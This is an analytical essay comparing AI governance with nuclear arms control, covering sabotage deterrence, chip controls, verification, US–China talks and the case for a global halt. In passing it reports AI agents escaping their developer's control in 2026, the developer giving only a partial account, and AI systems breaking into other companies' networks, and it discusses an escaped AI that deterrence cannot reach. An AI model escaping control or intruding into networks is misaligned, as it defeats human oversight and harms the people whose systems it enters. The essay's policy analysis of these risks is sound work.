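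This is the most damaging objection. In Ellsberg's terms, MAIM asks both countries to leave their most valuable asset as exposed to attack as bombers on a few airfields. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates the instability, and that frightened governments will think about sabotage whether or not anyone proposes it. They may well be right, but then MAIM is partly a forecast of how a war might start, and it offers protection only if the red lines and inspections are in place first.

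### Nobody can threaten a system that has nothing to lose

Nuclear deterrence worked on governments with cities to protect. An AI system that had escaped human control would have no cities, and people might not know its goals or where its copies were running. Threatening to destroy the data centres might only give it a reason to act sooner. Threats of sabotage can influence the people who would build such a system, but only until it escapes.

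The same danger gives the builders a reason to stop that the builders of the bomb never had, because an American bomb in 1946 threatened only other countries. Suppose the government in the earlier example thinks that success carries a 20% chance of losing control, and values that outcome at minus 1,000. Going ahead now has an expected value of 80 − 200 = −120, even if nobody threatens sabotage. The expected value turns negative once the chance of losing control passes one in eleven.

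This protection works only if leaders believe in the danger and think their rivals will hold back too. A leader who expects a rival to build the system anyway faces much the same risk whether or not he builds it, and may prefer to get there first. Some people inside AI companies already believe the danger is large. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%, yet Anthropic continues to build AI.

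### A lead that may keep paying

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology. One is that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off as a country builds more of them. A country that can certainly destroy a hundred enemy cities gains little from being able to destroy two hundred, so two rivals can agree to stop at roughly equal numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

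People still disagree about this five years later. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. They report that two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt this because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Wildeford makes the broader case against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", with real gains in some fields long before others. New medicines would still need trials, and factories would still have to make the new weapons.

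Mazarr's view implies that a country can tolerate being slightly behind in AI, as both superpowers did at times in the Cold War, while Hendrycks's implies that it can't, which would leave little basis for agreements that depend on equality. Nuclear history is no guide to which of them is right, because no country ever faced a weapon that could design its own successor.

### Can chips do the job of uranium?

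International control in 1946 depended on uranium, and advanced chips are usually proposed as the equivalent for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips much as they track enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that the similarity between chips and uranium is the most useful one. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced model requires many specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

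The comparison weakens after that. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but people can copy a trained model as often as they like, and once a developer releases one openly, nobody can get it back. Controlling chips still limits how many copies can run at once. Physics also keeps the amount of uranium needed for a bomb from falling very far, while researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a group with a tenth of the necessary chips would have enough in a little over three years. A limit on chips would therefore have to keep tightening to remain effective.

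Klyman and Piliero also see a clearer line between peaceful and military use in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can run a power station without making anything suitable for a bomb, whereas a model that helps chemists find medicines might also help someone make a nerve agent. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks this makes the nuclear line sound too natural. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that governments settled on rules they could agree to rather than the most foolproof ones.

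The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants expected to keep revising their list of dangerous activities, which supports her point. Governments could likewise set a threshold number of chips and argue about it for years. But a negotiated threshold protects only as much as the underlying technology allows, and no one has found an AI equivalent of low-enriched fuel.

### Checking without giving away secrets

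Zaidi and Dafoe also expected AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect a nuclear test or photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or streaming films.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares the problem to the test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to check might also spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

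Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Inspectors could find the data centres and their power supplies fairly easily, and the chips might one day be able to prove cryptographically how much work they had done without revealing the method. But each further check that reassures one country also reveals more of the other's technology. Better AI makes this worse, because analysts can use it to extract more secrets from the same records. Satellites eased the same problem for missiles, but nothing has yet done so for AI.

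Daley's agreement would only give each government some warning, without limiting what anybody builds. He thinks even that is plausible only while neither government expects a temporary lead to become permanent.

### Norms and talks between two governments

In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed that military decisions that use AI should always involve humans, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This could start a norm like the one against using nuclear weapons. But the nuclear norm had a sharp boundary, while "involve" can mean almost anything. The nuclear norm also grew stronger with each year that passed without a nuclear attack, and military AI can't build a similar record of non-use because armies already use it.

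Biddle cites a CNN story that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A human had been involved from the beginning, yet the information was false, and the military quickly prepared to stop the ship by force.

Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as a channel for AI safety, which makes it the nearest thing to the Cold War hotline. It might help with the false alarms that worry Arnold, since a government that sees a suspicious pile of chips could at least ask the other about it.

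It also helps that two countries have most of the computing power, much as two countries once had nearly all the bombs. Mueller thought the superpowers kept the peace partly because both were fairly satisfied with what they had. MIRI doubts this is true of the United States and China, since neither seems willing to accept second place in AI.

### Private firms and visible danger

Some of the other differences that Zaidi and Dafoe listed in 2021 have changed since:

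| Difference in 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private companies lead AI, while governments ran early nuclear work | Still true, though the head of a leading company has asked for laws to slow it |
| AI research was more open than nuclear research | Less true; Yudkowsky and Soares say OpenAI's agents began escaping in May 2026 and that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July |
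| The risk of AI accidents seemed subtle or fantastic | Less true; two companies have admitted that their systems broke into other companies' networks |
| AI had no Hiroshima | Still true |

Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced only two. A government can order a company to stop, which is easier than persuading a foreign power. But each company fears losing customers to the others, and a government that wants to win an AI race may be reluctant to give the order.

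In September 2026, Amodei called for less than a halt, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of seeking rules that suit it. Even so, no head of a uranium company asked Congress for such limits in 1946.

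The break-ins made the danger easier to see. Biddle describes a "global panic" that led to a bill requiring an emergency off switch and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Biddle thinks this attention is misplaced and careless military use is the more immediate danger. Visible harm doesn't guarantee control. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, and several people involved believed they could not stop it.

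### How much time is there to learn?

The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, when it had almost no others, so people saw what the weapon did years before anybody had enough bombs to destroy a civilisation. Governments then learned slowly, and the nuclear inspectorate did not open until twelve years after Hiroshima.

Amodei observes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major companies. He thinks another year or two of the same trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The nuclear inspectorate took 12 years to set up. An AI inspectorate that took as long, starting in 2026, would open in 2038.

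The escapes and break-ins of 2026 did far less damage than one atomic bomb, and they may give people some of the practice they got from the bombs of 1945. Mazarr expects more of such limited but serious incidents, which would leave time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive failure will leave nobody alive to learn from it. They worry that fixing small failures may not prepare anyone for a system much cleverer than its makers, aDifficulty that bombs don't pose because they behave the same way whether or not their designers understand them.

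### From "this" to "one of these"

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could stop competition from pushing the world into a future that almost nobody would have chosen. The example given is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory.

Assadi names three things that could stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or an advantage for defenders strong enough that communities could ignore their competitors. At least one of these seems necessary, but no particular one is.

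The estimated danger is lower if any one of several safeguards would be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a world government is 20%. If there isn't one, the chance of strong coordination is 30%, and if there is neither, the chance of a strong defensive advantage is also 30%. The chance of having none of the three is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. Someone who counted only world government would put the danger at 80%.

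The physicists could have made their claim in this form, saying that humanity needed world government, inspected agreements, or weapons that could survive an attack. Nothing since 1945 would have refuted it. But each added alternative weakens the claim, and ending the list with "or something else" would make it trivially true. Assadi's own claim is cautious, since it rests on how hard it is to see how humanity could manage without any of the three.

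The alternatives can also undermine one another. Mazarr wants countries to hide, disperse and harden their AI facilities so that nobody gains by attacking them. MAIM requires those facilities to stay vulnerable to attack. A government that pursued both would weaken each, so a list of alternatives may offer less protection than its length suggests.

### Five questions about a halt

Anyone who says that humanity needs a particular thing to survive advanced AI should be able to say what outcome it is needed for and by when, which substitutes they considered, who would build those substitutes, and what would count against the claim. The claim that a global halt is required shows why each answer matters.

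A halt might be required to prevent extinction, or only to keep the risk below some level. Greenblatt's guesses imply that a strong international agreement is not necessary for survival, but that keeping the risk of AI takeover no higher than 10% might well require one. A halt is temporary unless people intend never to build superintelligence. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent its *premature* creation, so something else has to make the later attempt safe.

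Advocates usually say that the halt must come before anyone builds a superintelligence. That deadline is sensible for a policy, but it makes a claim hard to test because nobody can know the date in advance. Biddle quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This has a date, but humanity's survival to 2030 would not refute it, because of the word "could". "Without a halt by 2030, AI will probably kill most people by 2040" would be a real forecast.

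The advocates of a halt have considered substitutes more carefully than most of the physicists did. MIRI considered sabotage and explained why it rejects it in its present form, though it would accept a version that stopped countries much earlier, at the chip stage. MIRI would also have to address slower development, warning agreements, resilience, and the chance that safety research succeeds in time. Showing that each is unreliable would not be enough. If four substitutes each had an independent 30% chance of being sufficient, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. The advocates' best argument is therefore that the substitutes share a weakness, because if they all failed for the same reason, such as alignment being extremely hard, that chance would fall towards 30%.

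People who reject a halt have to say who will build the alternatives. The US government could protect its bombers, as Wohlstetter proposed, without help from other countries, and it could build much of Mazarr's resilience alone too. Daley's monitoring needs cooperation from the US, China and the other countries that host the chips. A single company could slow down, but its competitors might overtake it. Brodie was right in 1946 that a retaliatory force could keep the peace, but the first missile submarine sailed fourteen years later. If there is much less time than that to prepare for advanced AI, an alternative that has only been proposed is not much more useful than an unsigned treaty.

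The clearest evidence against the claim that a halt is required would be a superintelligence that ran for many years without one and left people alive and in charge. Weaker evidence is available sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares present the escapes of 2026 as signs that their warnings were right. Anyone who counts the escapes as evidence for the claim has to accept that a year without them would have been evidence against it. Suppose such escapes had an 80% chance of happening that year if a halt is required and a 40% chance if it isn't. Someone who started out 50% sure that a halt is required should now be 67% sure. If there had been no escapes in 2026, they should have dropped to 25%.
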